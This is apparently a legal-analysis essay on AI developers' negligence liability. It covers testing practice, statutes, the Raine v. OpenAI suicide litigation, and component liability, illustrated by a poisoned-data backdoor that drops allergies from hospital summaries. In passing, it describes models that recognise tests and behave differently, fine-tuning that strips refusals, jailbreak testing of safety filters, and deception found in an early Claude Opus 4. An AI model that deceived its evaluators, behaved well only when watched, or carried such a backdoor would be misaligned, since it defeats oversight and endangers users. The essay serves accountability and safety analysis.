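Testers may also underestimate what a model can do. A model that fails at a task on its own may succeed with a better prompt, more time, or a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and lets it work in repeated steps. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, attributes this observation to Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, and adds that a claim about a model's abilities is a claim about the set-up used to test it. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test measured and what the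 model could have done with a better set-up.

This gap is how capability-triggered misuse can follow a reassuring test. Suppose a developer finds that its model cannot break into a well-defended computer network. After the release, a criminal connects the model to better hacking tools and lets it try hundreds of times, and it succeeds. The weights are the same ones that the developer tested. (Whether the criminal's act breaks the chain of causation is a separate matter.)

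Evaluators know that their results may be too low. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator that measures the length of task models can complete, spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time improving the scaffolds for two models and gave the others less attention. It treated all the results as lower bounds. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) also describes its results as a conservative lower bound, even though the testers gave models larger budgets for each problem and let them resubmit answers. More elaborate methods, such as exploring several approaches and checking each one, might have raised the scores further.

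There are more warnings about the gap than good measurements of it. Li and colleagues measured it for the ability to recognise tests. An earlier study had used the same five questions for every model, chosen because they worked well on one. When Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model separately, the measured ability rose by up to 0.08 on the same scale. Part of the apparent difference between models therefore came from how well the questions suited them. That is a substantial change from wording alone, but it is little evidence of how much a scaffold would add to a model's skill at hacking or chemistry.

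Published evaluations also lag behind the best available systems. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites Gringras and Salahshoor's audit of 4,766 papers, which compared the systems academics tested with the best available at the time. The median paper was 10.85 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. This gap partly reflects researchers' use of older or cheaper models, so it does not measure how much better tools would improve any one model. But it gives developers a reason not to treat the academic literature as proof that AI systems still lack a dangerous ability.

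The gap can grow after release, even if nobody changes the model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models built scaffolds that improved weaker models without altering their weights. On a test of reasoning about what other people believe, the best scaffolds broke the problem into rules that the weaker model could follow. Stronger models that spent more effort on reasoning built better scaffolds. A model that is harmless at release may therefore become more capable when someone uses a newer, better model to write a scaffold for it. The original testers could not have tried that scaffold, because the model that wrote it did not yet exist.

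Further training can change a released model more directly. Domingues and colleagues cite studies in which small amounts of additional training made models less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the training examples were harmless. A developer that publishes its weights cannot prevent users from doing this, but before release it can train a copy of the model to comply and test what the copy can do. If fine-tuning that was cheap and familiar at the time would have exposed an ability, the developer will struggle to argue that the ability was undiscoverable.

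### Which failures would more testing find?

More tests of the same kind will find failures that happen at random in the sort of use the tests represent. After an accident, the parties may be able to estimate the failure rate from records of real use and calculate the chance that a given number of tests would have caught the failure. To show a better than even chance of catching a one-in-a-million failure, the plaintiff needs about 693,000 representative tests. For emergent misalignment at the rates above, a few suitable questions would be enough.

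If the model behaved well because it recognised the tests, or if the tests left out the kind of request that caused the harm, the plaintiff has to propose a different test. This could be replaying real conversations, or adjusting the model's internal activations during testing so that it behaves as it does with real users. The second method worked in a 2025 experiment by Tim Hua and colleagues, but on a model they had trained to behave differently under test. A plaintiff would need evidence that it would also have worked on the model that caused the harm.

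No test at release would have found an ability that depends on a technique invented later. An expert who brings out that ability two years later with newer tools proves only that the model had it at release. The plaintiff needs an expert who can bring it out with tools that were available at release.

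## What evaluation practice would count as reasonable inspection?

A plaintiff who can name a test that would have caught the defect must still prove that a careful developer would have run it. Courts have barely begun to consider which tests a foundation model needs. For now, both sides must argue from older cases about other products, what developers already do, and a few new statutes and voluntary codes.

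### Custom, expertise and statute

The leading American case on trade custom concerns radios on tugboats. In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale off New Jersey sank two of the barges. The day's weather broadcasts had given some warning. The master of another tug heard the forecast, saw his barometer falling and took shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater, and three more tugs followed him. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, which had no working receivers, carried on. At the time, most tug owners did not supply radios.

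Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable anyway in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). He accepted that following a trade's usual practice is often enough to show reasonable care. But a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". A suitable receiver cost little. Causation was easy to show, because the four tugs that took shelter had shown what a master who heard the forecast would do.

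The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a later edition of the summary of American case law, follows the same approach. Following custom is evidence of care and departing from it is evidence of carelessness, but neither is conclusive. Van der Merwe and colleagues, however, say that courts treat failure to follow an industry's safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence.

Custom is a less reliable guide in AI than in towing, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models and they watch each other closely. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that one company's irresponsible practices could spread to its competitors. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, its policy on severe risks, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under *T.J. Hooper*, the rival's conduct would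 be relevant evidence but would not excuse OpenAI's conduct.

Developers might ask courts to defer to their industry's evaluation practice as courts defer to doctors, but the comparison seems weak. American courts have traditionally let the medical profession's own practice define reasonable care, partly because jurors cannot easily judge medical treatment for themselves. Jurors will find AI evaluations at least as hard to judge. But AI evaluation does not yet have what medicine has, which is licensing, long training and a large body of practitioners who do not all work for the companies being sued.

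A manufacturer must also know what an expert in its field would know. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for an insulation worker who had become fatally ill from asbestos. The court required manufacturers to keep up with scientific research and to test their products, and it held that the extent of the research "must be commensurate with the dangers involved". A developer therefore can't defend itself by saying its engineers had not read the published work on backdoors or emergent misalignment, even if a competitor wrote it.

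If a defendant broke a safety law, many courts treat the violation as negligence in itself, provided that the law was meant to prevent that kind of accident and to protect people like the plaintiff. In California, such a violation creates a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can try to rebut. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts usually regard compliance with the law as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability, unless a legislature has decided otherwise.

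Technical standards and a company's own safety policy usually count only as evidence. This makes sense for internal policies, because otherwise developers could reduce their risk of being sued by promising less.

### What the leading developers do

Before a major release, the leading developers test for dangerous capabilities, such as whether the model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. OpenAI's framework sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has similar thresholds, called critical capability levels. Both companies plan stronger safeguards for models that reach these thresholds.

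In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against weapons misuse, although it had not established that the model needed them. The company explained that it could no longer rule out the danger. Because Anthropic took this precaution without first finding a defect, a plaintiff in a case about an undiscoverable defect could cite it as evidence that a developer can respond to the limits of its own tests.

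Red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, is also standard. Developers usually publish the results in a system card, a report that accompanies a model. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) describes more than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages.

Developers test their safeguards separately from the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, describes filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs for help with weapons. In more than 3,000 hours of testing a prototype, 183 invited outsiders failed to find a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past the filters on every forbidden question. A more practical version cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%, but it needed 23.7% more computing power and raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points.

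Those figures are unusually helpful to a court because they give both the burden of a precaution and its benefit, as Hand's formula requires, but they come from the company that built the filters. In a public trial of about a week, four participants got through all eight levels of the challenge. The earlier 3,000 hours of testing were evidence that the filters were strong, but did not show that they would stop everyone who tried to get past them.

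Alignment audits, which are newer, look for what a model tends to do, such as deceiving its users or sabotaging a task, instead of what it can do. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that Apollo Research found so much deception in an early version that it advised against releasing that version at all. Anthropic trained the model further before release. The episode would help a plaintiff in a different case prove that a developer would have acted on a bad result.

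Some developers also release in stages. OpenAI published its GPT-2 model in progressively larger versions over nine months of 2019 while watching for misuse. A staged release is partly an inspection, because real users can reveal faults while few people are exposed to them. After release, companies that run their own models online can scan conversations for signs of danger.

A court could fairly call capability tests and red-teaming customary among the leading developers. It is harder to identify a custom about how long the tests should last, how hard the testers should try or what result should stop a release. A plaintiff will rarely find that a major developer did no testing, so most disputes are likely to be about these details.

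### Outside inspectors

Until recently, outside testers mostly saw what a developer chose to show them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR would have access much like that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can insist on narrow redactions.

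OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Each assessor has an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication.

The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right, because these assessors are there at the companies' invitation, while a bank can't send its examiners away. Ramakrishnan argues for something closer to the banking model, with government bodies or credibly neutral experts empowered to check that developers investigate their risks properly. He thinks liability alone can't ensure that they do, because the public depends on developers to discover risks that lawsuits discourage them from looking for.

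Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophe through misalignment. METR, an outside reviewer, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. It judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Material that Anthropic had withheld from the public also lowered METR's opinion of the company's monitoring.

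This review does not show that Anthropic was negligent. Reasonable care has never required a manufacturer to rule out every danger with confidence, and METR agreed with the company's overall conclusion. But a future plaintiff could cite the review as a warning. If the low risk depends on limited capabilities, Anthropic cannot reuse the conclusion for a much more capable model without new evidence. A developer that receives such a review and changes nothing would have trouble persuading a jury that it did not know its inspection was weak.

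### What the rules require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies that develop such models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. In the framework, the company has to explain how it tests for catastrophic capabilities, what thresholds it uses and how it decides whether its safeguards are good enough. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose to what extent it used outside evaluators, though the law doesn't require it to use any.

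SB 53 requires the company to inspect but lets it choose most of the tests and thresholds, so the statute does not set a standard for the inspection. A plaintiff could still use the statute if the company promised a test in its framework and then did not run it.

However, SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A family whose child died after talking to a chatbot would struggle to show that the legislature passed the law to prevent that kind of harm. Without that showing, the family could not use the presumption of negligence and would again have to rely on custom and expert evidence. The law also does not cover dangerous models trained with less computing power than its threshold.

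New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's 2025 version would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which is close to a negligence standard. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

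European law addresses the testing more directly. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and carry out and document adversarial testing. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to trying as hard to bring out a model's abilities as likely misusers would and, with some exceptions, to using independent outside evaluators. An American court would not have to follow the code, but it could treat the code as evidence that such tests are feasible, especially if the defendant had signed it and already ran the tests for Europe.

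The main American guidance comes from NIST, the federal standards agency. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) gives organisations a general process for identifying, measuring and managing risks. The second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is more specific, and recommends measuring the risk of misuse before release and gathering information about it afterward. Both are voluntary, but Texas gives companies that substantially follow NIST's guidance a defence in state enforcement actions, though not in negligence suits.

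The federal government has mostly relied on agreements with developers. Vice President JD Vance praised that approach over regulation when the administration presented its AI accord in September 2026 (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord, which contains voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

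Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company has now agreed to set up an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and an independent committee of each board should aim to meet by then to review compliance. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

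Missing one of these dates would not break any law. But six of the largest companies have accepted that outside audits are practical, which makes it hard for any of them to argue later that an audit was too burdensome. If they all keep the promise, outside audits will be an industry custom within months. A company that hires an auditor but gives it little to examine would comply with the accord but might still be negligent.

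An executive order of June 2026 also lets the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives it, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. A rejected draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14. A developer that used this early review could cite it as evidence of care, but how much it proved would depend on what the government tested.

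### How the Raine case pleads testing

*Raine v. OpenAI* could produce one of the first rulings on how much testing is enough. Adam Raine's parents allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought forward the launch of GPT-4o and personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. They add that, "according to reports", OpenAI squeezed months of evaluation into one week. Other families have repeated this claim, including in Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* reports that some of the complaints contrast that week with the months OpenAI spent evaluating the earlier GPT-4.

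A jury would probably find a week of testing alarming, but the allegation has two weaknesses. First, according to OpenAI's own system card, outside red-teaming began in early March 2024, more than two months before the launch on 13 May, so the testing as a whole took longer than a week. (Red-teaming also continued until late June, which a plaintiff might call evidence that OpenAI launched before it had finished.) Second, the *Washington Post* article *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* (2024) describes the hurried tests as part of a protocol for preventing catastrophic harm. Extra weeks of testing whether GPT-4o could help build a weapon would probably have revealed nothing about how it talks to a suicidal teenager. The Raines need to show that OpenAI cut short a test that was relevant to the danger to their son.

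The complaint makes a more promising criticism about the kind of test OpenAI used. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* explains that the complaint faults the company for evaluating a later model, GPT-5, almost entirely with isolated prompts, although it had designed GPT-4o for long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can be less reliable in long exchanges, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". That was after Adam's death in April 2025, and under *Roe*, the company cannot be judged by what it learned later.

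But the *GPT-4o System Card*, which OpenAI published in August 2024, had already reported that some early testers seemed to be forming a bond with the model, and had called for more study of how such effects develop over longer periods. The complaint dates the relevant conversations from September. A plaintiff could argue that OpenAI had identified the right question before Adam was at risk and should have run tests to answer it.

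The family also has a theory of liability that does not depend on testing. TIME reports that OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required the model to refuse conversations about self-harm. Before releasing GPT-4o, the company changed them so that the model should not "change or quit the conversation", though it still should not encourage self-harm. If OpenAI was careless in giving that instruction, the family has a claim like the fitter's against the drift's manufacturer in *Davie*.

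OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its court filing, the company argues that the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company objects that the original complaint quoted his chats selectively. *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports that OpenAI also invokes Section 230 in the filing, a federal statute that often protects online platforms from liability for what their users post.

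OpenAI's statement that GPT-4o passed thorough mental health testing could help or hurt the company. The tests are good evidence of care if they resembled real conversations with distressed users. If they consisted of single questions, the good results mainly show that OpenAI had chosen a test the model could pass.

The case has moved slowly. At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge joined it with about a dozen similar suits so that one court could handle their common issues, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) adds that the cases were then on hold until a trial judge was assigned. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 suits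 before Judge Ethan Schulman by 1 December. KQED reported the same day that the families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. One of the main disputes is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, which affects the product liability claims more than the negligence claim.

### Duties after release

The duty of reasonable care continues after a product goes on sale. In the leading case, *Comstock v. General Motors* (1959), General Motors had discovered that the power brakes on some 1953 Buicks could fail. It sent dealers repair kits but did not warn the owners. One owner's brakes failed and he took the car to a dealer, where an employee forgot about the fault, drove the car and crushed a mechanic's leg. The Michigan Supreme Court held that a manufacturer must promptly warn of a life-threatening latent defect that it learns of soon after the product reaches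 the market.

Many states now recognise some duty to warn about a product's dangers after it is sold. The *Restatement* would impose this duty when the seller knows or should know of a substantial danger, can identify the people at risk, and can reach them with a warning they can act on. The danger must also be serious enough to justify the burden of warning them. Courts are much less willing to make a manufacturer recall a product unless a statute or regulator requires it.

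A developer that runs its model online meets these conditions more easily than a carmaker. It can contact every account holder, and it can often change or withdraw the model within hours. Because it supplies the model anew each day, *Roe* gives it no protection if it learns of a danger and leaves the service running. A developer that has published its model's weights may not know who has copies and may be able to do little more than issue a public notice.

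A developer would learn of such dangers through monitoring, and the Raines' allegations about monitoring may be stronger than those about pre-release tests. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Weekly flags rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 by April. The complaint alleges that OpenAI could have ended the conversations or sent them for human review but never stopped any of them, even though it already blocked some requests for copyrighted text automatically.

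If this is true, nobody needs to ask whether the danger to Adam was discoverable. The family would say that OpenAI's software had already detected it. OpenAI could respond that an automated score doesn't mean any person knew, and that intervening whenever a message is flagged would disturb many users who are in no danger. The software also had limits. According to the complaint, it scored the last image Adam sent at 0% for self-harm risk. Still, hundreds of flags on one account are stronger evidence of danger than a single doubtful flag.

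A developer's duty to people whom its users might attack is less clear. A woman is suing OpenAI over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. As in *Tarasoff*, the answer may depend largely on how specific the warning signs were.

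Fixing the problem should not count against the developer. American courts generally do not let a plaintiff use later safety improvements to prove earlier negligence, because companies might otherwise delay those improvements. The parental controls that OpenAI added after Adam Raine's death therefore do little to prove that the company was careless before.

California's SB 243, which also took effect in January 2026, goes beyond the common law. It requires companies that offer companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services, and it lets injured users sue. The law took effect too late to help the Raines, and companies may dispute whether a general assistant is a companion chatbot.

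### What a court could expect at each level of danger

Cardozo's principle that caution should grow with danger suggests the following list. "Customary" means common among the leading developers. "Only proposed" means that researchers, voluntary codes or individual companies have put the test forward, but neither American law nor general practice yet requires it.

| Type of model | What a court could expect | Status in December 2026 |
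|---|---|---|
| Any widely used model | Red-teaming and repeated tests for known failures, with records of the results | Customary |
| Any widely used model | Tests on realistic conversations, including long ones | Only proposed, though OpenAI replays past conversations |
| Any widely used model | Prompt warning or correction once the developer knows of a serious danger | Required by law in many states, with varying conditions |
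| Chatbot that people may turn to in a crisis | A protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts | Required by law in California for companion chatbots |
| Chatbot that people may turn to in a crisis | Monitoring that leads to human review or another effective response | Monitoring is customary; a required response is only proposed |
| Agent with access to real computer systems | An audit for deception, sabotage and unauthorised actions | Customary, though its depth varies |
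| Agent with access to real computer systems | Checks on containment before hacking tests, and live monitoring of the tests | Only proposed |
| Model that might help cause a catastrophe | Tests of dangerous capabilities and of safeguards | Required by law in the EU, and in California for large developers under their own frameworks |
| Model that might help cause a catastrophe | Elicitation as thorough as a capable criminal's | Only proposed in the US; part of the EU code |
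| Model that might help cause a catastrophe | Inspection by outsiders with deep access | Only proposed, though Anthropic and OpenAI have begun it and six companies have promised audits |
| Model that might help cause a catastrophe | Release in stages, starting with trusted users | Only proposed, though some developers do it |
| Model that might help cause a catastrophe | Reports of serious incidents to the authorities | Required by law in California and the EU, and in New York from January 2027 |

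A model may belong to several of these groups, and its developer would then need to meet the expectations for each. The list reflects expectations as of late 2026, but a court judging GPT-4o's release would have to ask what was reasonable in May 2024, before SB 53, the EU code and most arrangements for outside assessors existed.

Among the items that are only proposed, tests on long conversations look most like the radios in *T.J. Hooper*. Developers know that people have long conversations with chatbots, the possible harm includes death, and a company can simulate thousands of conversations for much less than it spends on training. The main difficulty is deciding how a chatbot should respond at each point in a conversation that gradually becomes dangerous. Clinicians may disagree about that, but they would probably agree on the worst responses, and a test that caught only those would still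 be worth running.

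## Who must inspect when a product is built on someone else's model?

Many companies build their AI products on another company's model, much as Buick fitted its cars with wheels from Imperial. Cardozo held that Imperial's good reputation did not excuse Buick from inspecting the wheels, but he left open whether Imperial would have owed MacPherson anything. A badly made wheel would usually reach a driver only if Buick also failed to inspect it, and Cardozo thought this second failure might make the wheel maker's carelessness too remote a cause of the injury to make it liable. On that view, a model developer could often escape liability by blaming the deployer that should have caught the defect.

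### The glassmaker and the bottler

Cardozo's court settled the question sixteen years later in *Smith v. Peerless Glass Co.* (1932), in an opinion by Judge Crouch. Adeline Smith, who worked at her father's roadside soda stand, lost the sight of one eye when a bottle exploded. Peerless had made the bottle, and Minck Brothers had filled it. The glass had striae, small surface ridges that can make a bottle crack when it touches something cold. Crouch held that a careless manufacturer may be liable to the user whether it made a component or the finished product.

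The two companies did not have to run the same tests. Peerless examined six bottles in every 2,880, and only to check that the glass had cooled properly. Examining every bottle that way seems not to have been feasible, but the jury accepted that glassmakers customarily tested bottles by dipping them in hot water and then cold. Peerless lost because it had not used an ordinary test of that kind.

Minck washed every bottle, looked at it under a strong light, and pressure-tested one or two from each gross. No evidence showed that Minck knew about striae or that any bottler used the hot-and-cold test. The plaintiff's expert knew how bottles were made but not how they were filled. *Negligence* (1931), a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, records that an intermediate court held both companies liable. Crouch's court later gave Minck a new trial.

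Crouch did not excuse Minck from testing just because it bought from a reputable glassmaker, or excuse Peerless just because Minck was likely to test. Those circumstances were "merely evidential facts" for deciding how much care was reasonable. A reasonable inspection may therefore reveal a defect at the glassworks but not at the bottling plant, and the same could be true of a model's developer and its deployer.

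### Sound components in dangerous products

A component can also be sound on its own and become dangerous in the product that someone builds around it. McArthur Davis, a factory worker in Memphis, reached into a metal press to clear scrap, and the press crushed his hand when a colleague restarted the line. The press, made by Komatsu, had a light beam that stopped the line if anything blocked the beam. But the line's layout put a robot in the beam's path, so the line could run only with the beam switched off.

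A federal appeals court asked Tennessee's highest court when a component maker is liable for this kind of accident. Justice Drowota (2001), in *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation*, answered by adopting section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. Under section 5, a component supplier may be liable in two situations:

- The component is itself defective, and the defect causes the harm.
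- The supplier substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

The official comments explain that it would be unfair to make a supplier scrutinise a product it had no role in developing. Giving technical advice about the component does not by itself count as substantial participation.

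A backdoor that was in the model when the developer released it would be a defect in the component. A general-purpose model that writes good letters but miscalculates drug doses is more like the press. If a company builds a dosing tool on it, the developer has a good argument that the model was sound and the tool was not, unless the developer's own engineers helped design the tool. Emergent misalignment is harder to classify. The deployer's fine-tuning triggers it, but a plaintiff could argue that a model that turns malicious after training on bad car advice was already defective.

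In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied section 5 to AI. Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to chatbots on the Character A.I. app. Google argued that it had not made the app. The judge let the component claim against Google continue because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app's model and supplied the computing power it depended on. Google would not have been a component supplier if the app had merely used technology similar to what Google had published.

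At that stage the judge had to accept the allegations as true, so the ruling shows only that the claim was arguable. Her reliance on computing power is also open to question, because many AI companies rent their computers from suppliers that do not usually help design what runs on them.

### Did the maker expect someone else to check?

English law reached a similar rule by asking whether anyone was likely to examine the product on its way to the user. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), a House of Lords case, a woman alleged that she had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposed snail. Lord Atkin held that a manufacturer owes the consumer a duty if it intends the product to reach her as it left the factory, with "no reasonable possibility of intermediate examination", and knows that carelessness will injure her. This is close to Cardozo's condition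 that people will use the product "without new tests", which Lord Macmillan quoted in his speech.

Lord Atkin admired Cardozo's opinion but was unsure whether MacPherson himself would have won in Britain, because the dealer might have had a chance to examine the car. He also discussed an earlier case in which a railway company passed on a coal wagon with a defective brake. The company was not liable to the workmen the brake injured, because a second railway had taken over the wagon and had ample opportunity to inspect it.

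The Privy Council's decision in *Grant v Australian Knitting Mills* (1935) limits how far an AI developer could rely on a deployer's chance to examine the model. Dr Grant developed severe dermatitis from woollen underpants that contained leftover sulphites. The shop had opened the packets, and the manufacturer argued that someone might have tampered with the garments. The judges replied that the mere possibility of tampering was not enough. The underpants had reached Grant with the defect they had when they left the factory, and no reasonable examination would have detected it. On this reasoning, a chance to examine a model should protect its developer only if the examination could have revealed the defect.

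The judges also noted that the manufacturer did not expect customers to wash the underpants before wearing them, although washing might have removed the chemical. A developer that publishes its model's weights does expect others to fine-tune them, and fine-tuning sometimes weakens a backdoor. This difference probably doesn't help the developer much, because deployers fine-tune a model to improve it at their task rather than to remove backdoors, and some backdoors survive even safety training.

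### What each company can inspect

The table applies Crouch's approach to the usual AI supply chain. The last column is an argument about what reasonable care would allow, not settled law.

| Who | What it can see | What it can test | What it may leave to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Its own data and where they came from | Accuracy and signs of tampering | The behaviour of the trained model |
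| Model developer | Training data, weights, activations and outputs, but few details of later uses | Hidden behaviour, dangerous abilities and safeguards | Suitability for a use it did not help design |
| Fine-tuner that has the weights | Weights, activations, outputs and its own data, but rarely all the original data | Backdoors, using scanners, and changes caused by its own training | Screening of the original data |
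| Deployer that uses an interface | Outputs, its own data and the setting in which people use the product | Behaviour on realistic tasks | Inspection of the weights, if the developer gives good evidence of having done it |
| User | The answers it receives | Whether those answers make sense, as far as its expertise allows | Most technical testing |

A company can fit in more than one row. It may also lose the ability to inspect something it once could, for example if a developer deletes its training data.

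### A backdoor in hospital software

Suppose a software firm downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has published) and fine-tunes it to summarise patients' records for a hospital. An attacker had poisoned the original training data, so the summary leaves out the patient's allergies whenever a record contains a certain phrase. A doctor relies on one of these summaries and prescribes penicillin, and the patient has a severe allergic reaction.

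The firm is in much the same position as Buick. It makes the finished product, it chose the model, and it has the weights. It should at least confirm that it downloaded the genuine file and test the tool on realistic records. If the model is small enough for a public backdoor scanner to work well, the firm should probably run one. But *Smith* suggests that the patient's lawyer will need a witness who knows the medical software business. Evidence that model developers scan for backdoors does not prove that a careful software firm would. The lawyer's task is easier than in *Smith* because the danger is now public knowledge and a missed allergy can kill. The patient must still prove causation, which depends on how well the scanner detects that kind of backdoor.

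Some scanners would be the wrong choice for a firm that builds on someone else's model. Khilar's scanner compares the firm's model with a trusted original, so if the original already contains the backdoor, the scanner may show only the firm's own harmless changes.

The model's developer could not escape liability just by showing that the firm should have found the backdoor. Under both *Smith* and section 5, the patient can also sue a component maker. In negligence, the patient would have to prove that the developer was careless, perhaps in screening its training data. The developer might also argue that the firm's fine-tuning caused the problem. Because the original weights are public, an expert can test that argument by giving the original model a record that contains the phrase. If its summary also omits the allergies, the defect was probably there before the fine-tuning.

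The hospital has a stronger claim than the firm to rely on its supplier because, like Cardozo's employer who buys a tool for a workman, it is not in the business of making what it bought. It should still try the tool on its own records and tell doctors how far to trust it. But it should be careful about making doctors the main safeguard. Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, warns that a person who supervises an AI system can shield its maker from liability without being able to tell when the system is wrong. A doctor can check a patient's allergies in the original record, but a summary that requires doctors to reread the record saves them little time.

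Suppose a second firm builds the same tool on a closed model, which it can use only by sending records through the developer's interface and receiving summaries. Its tests on realistic records will almost certainly not include the secret phrase. The firm can't scan the weights or examine the activations, so it is not careless for omitting those checks.

Choosing a closed model should not by itself count as carelessness, although the firm should ask what the developer has tested. The patient might argue that the firm chose a model it could not inspect, as Buick chose painted wheels. But the firm, unlike Buick, may have no equally good alternative that it could inspect, and the closed model's developer may be much better than the firm at finding backdoors.

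Both firms could also have used an ordinary program to copy the allergies directly from the record into the summary. That would have prevented the injury without anyone finding the backdoor. The patient may have a stronger claim over the lack of such a program than over the lack of a scan, especially against the second firm.

### Where the comparison with Buick breaks down

Buick could have had someone inspect each wheel, but a small deployer may have nobody who can interpret a model's weights, even if it has access to them. Courts limited component makers' liability partly because those companies would otherwise have to hire experts to second-guess products outside their own business. A deployer, which makes the finished product, could raise the same objection about a component if a court expected it to examine a foundation model as thoroughly as the developer does.

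It would also be wasteful, because copies of a model are identical and one thorough inspection by the developer can serve every deployer. Imperial's wheels, by contrast, came from different pieces of wood, so one sound wheel proved little about the next. But the developer cannot test every use. The deployer may be the only one who knows that a model will summarise allergies, or that its users write in medical abbreviations. It makes sense for the developer to look for hidden defects in the model and for the deployer to test the finished product in its setting.

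The law may not follow that division closely. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, the British government said in 2024 that businesses using AI might be "on the hook" for risks from further up the supply chain that they could not fully understand. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on how English law applies to AI harms. Freshfields, another law firm, quotes its conclusion that "a developer and/or deployer" would very probably be liable for harm caused by an AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. That wording does not settle how the two should share the loss.

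### Contracts, shared tests and open weights

Companies can settle part of this question by contract. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) explains that a foundation model developer may try to exclude liability for a customer's use of the model and make the deployer responsible for testing. Such a term can decide which company finally bears the loss, but the injured patient never agreed to it. The Privy Council treated the manufacturer's liability to Grant as independent of any contract.

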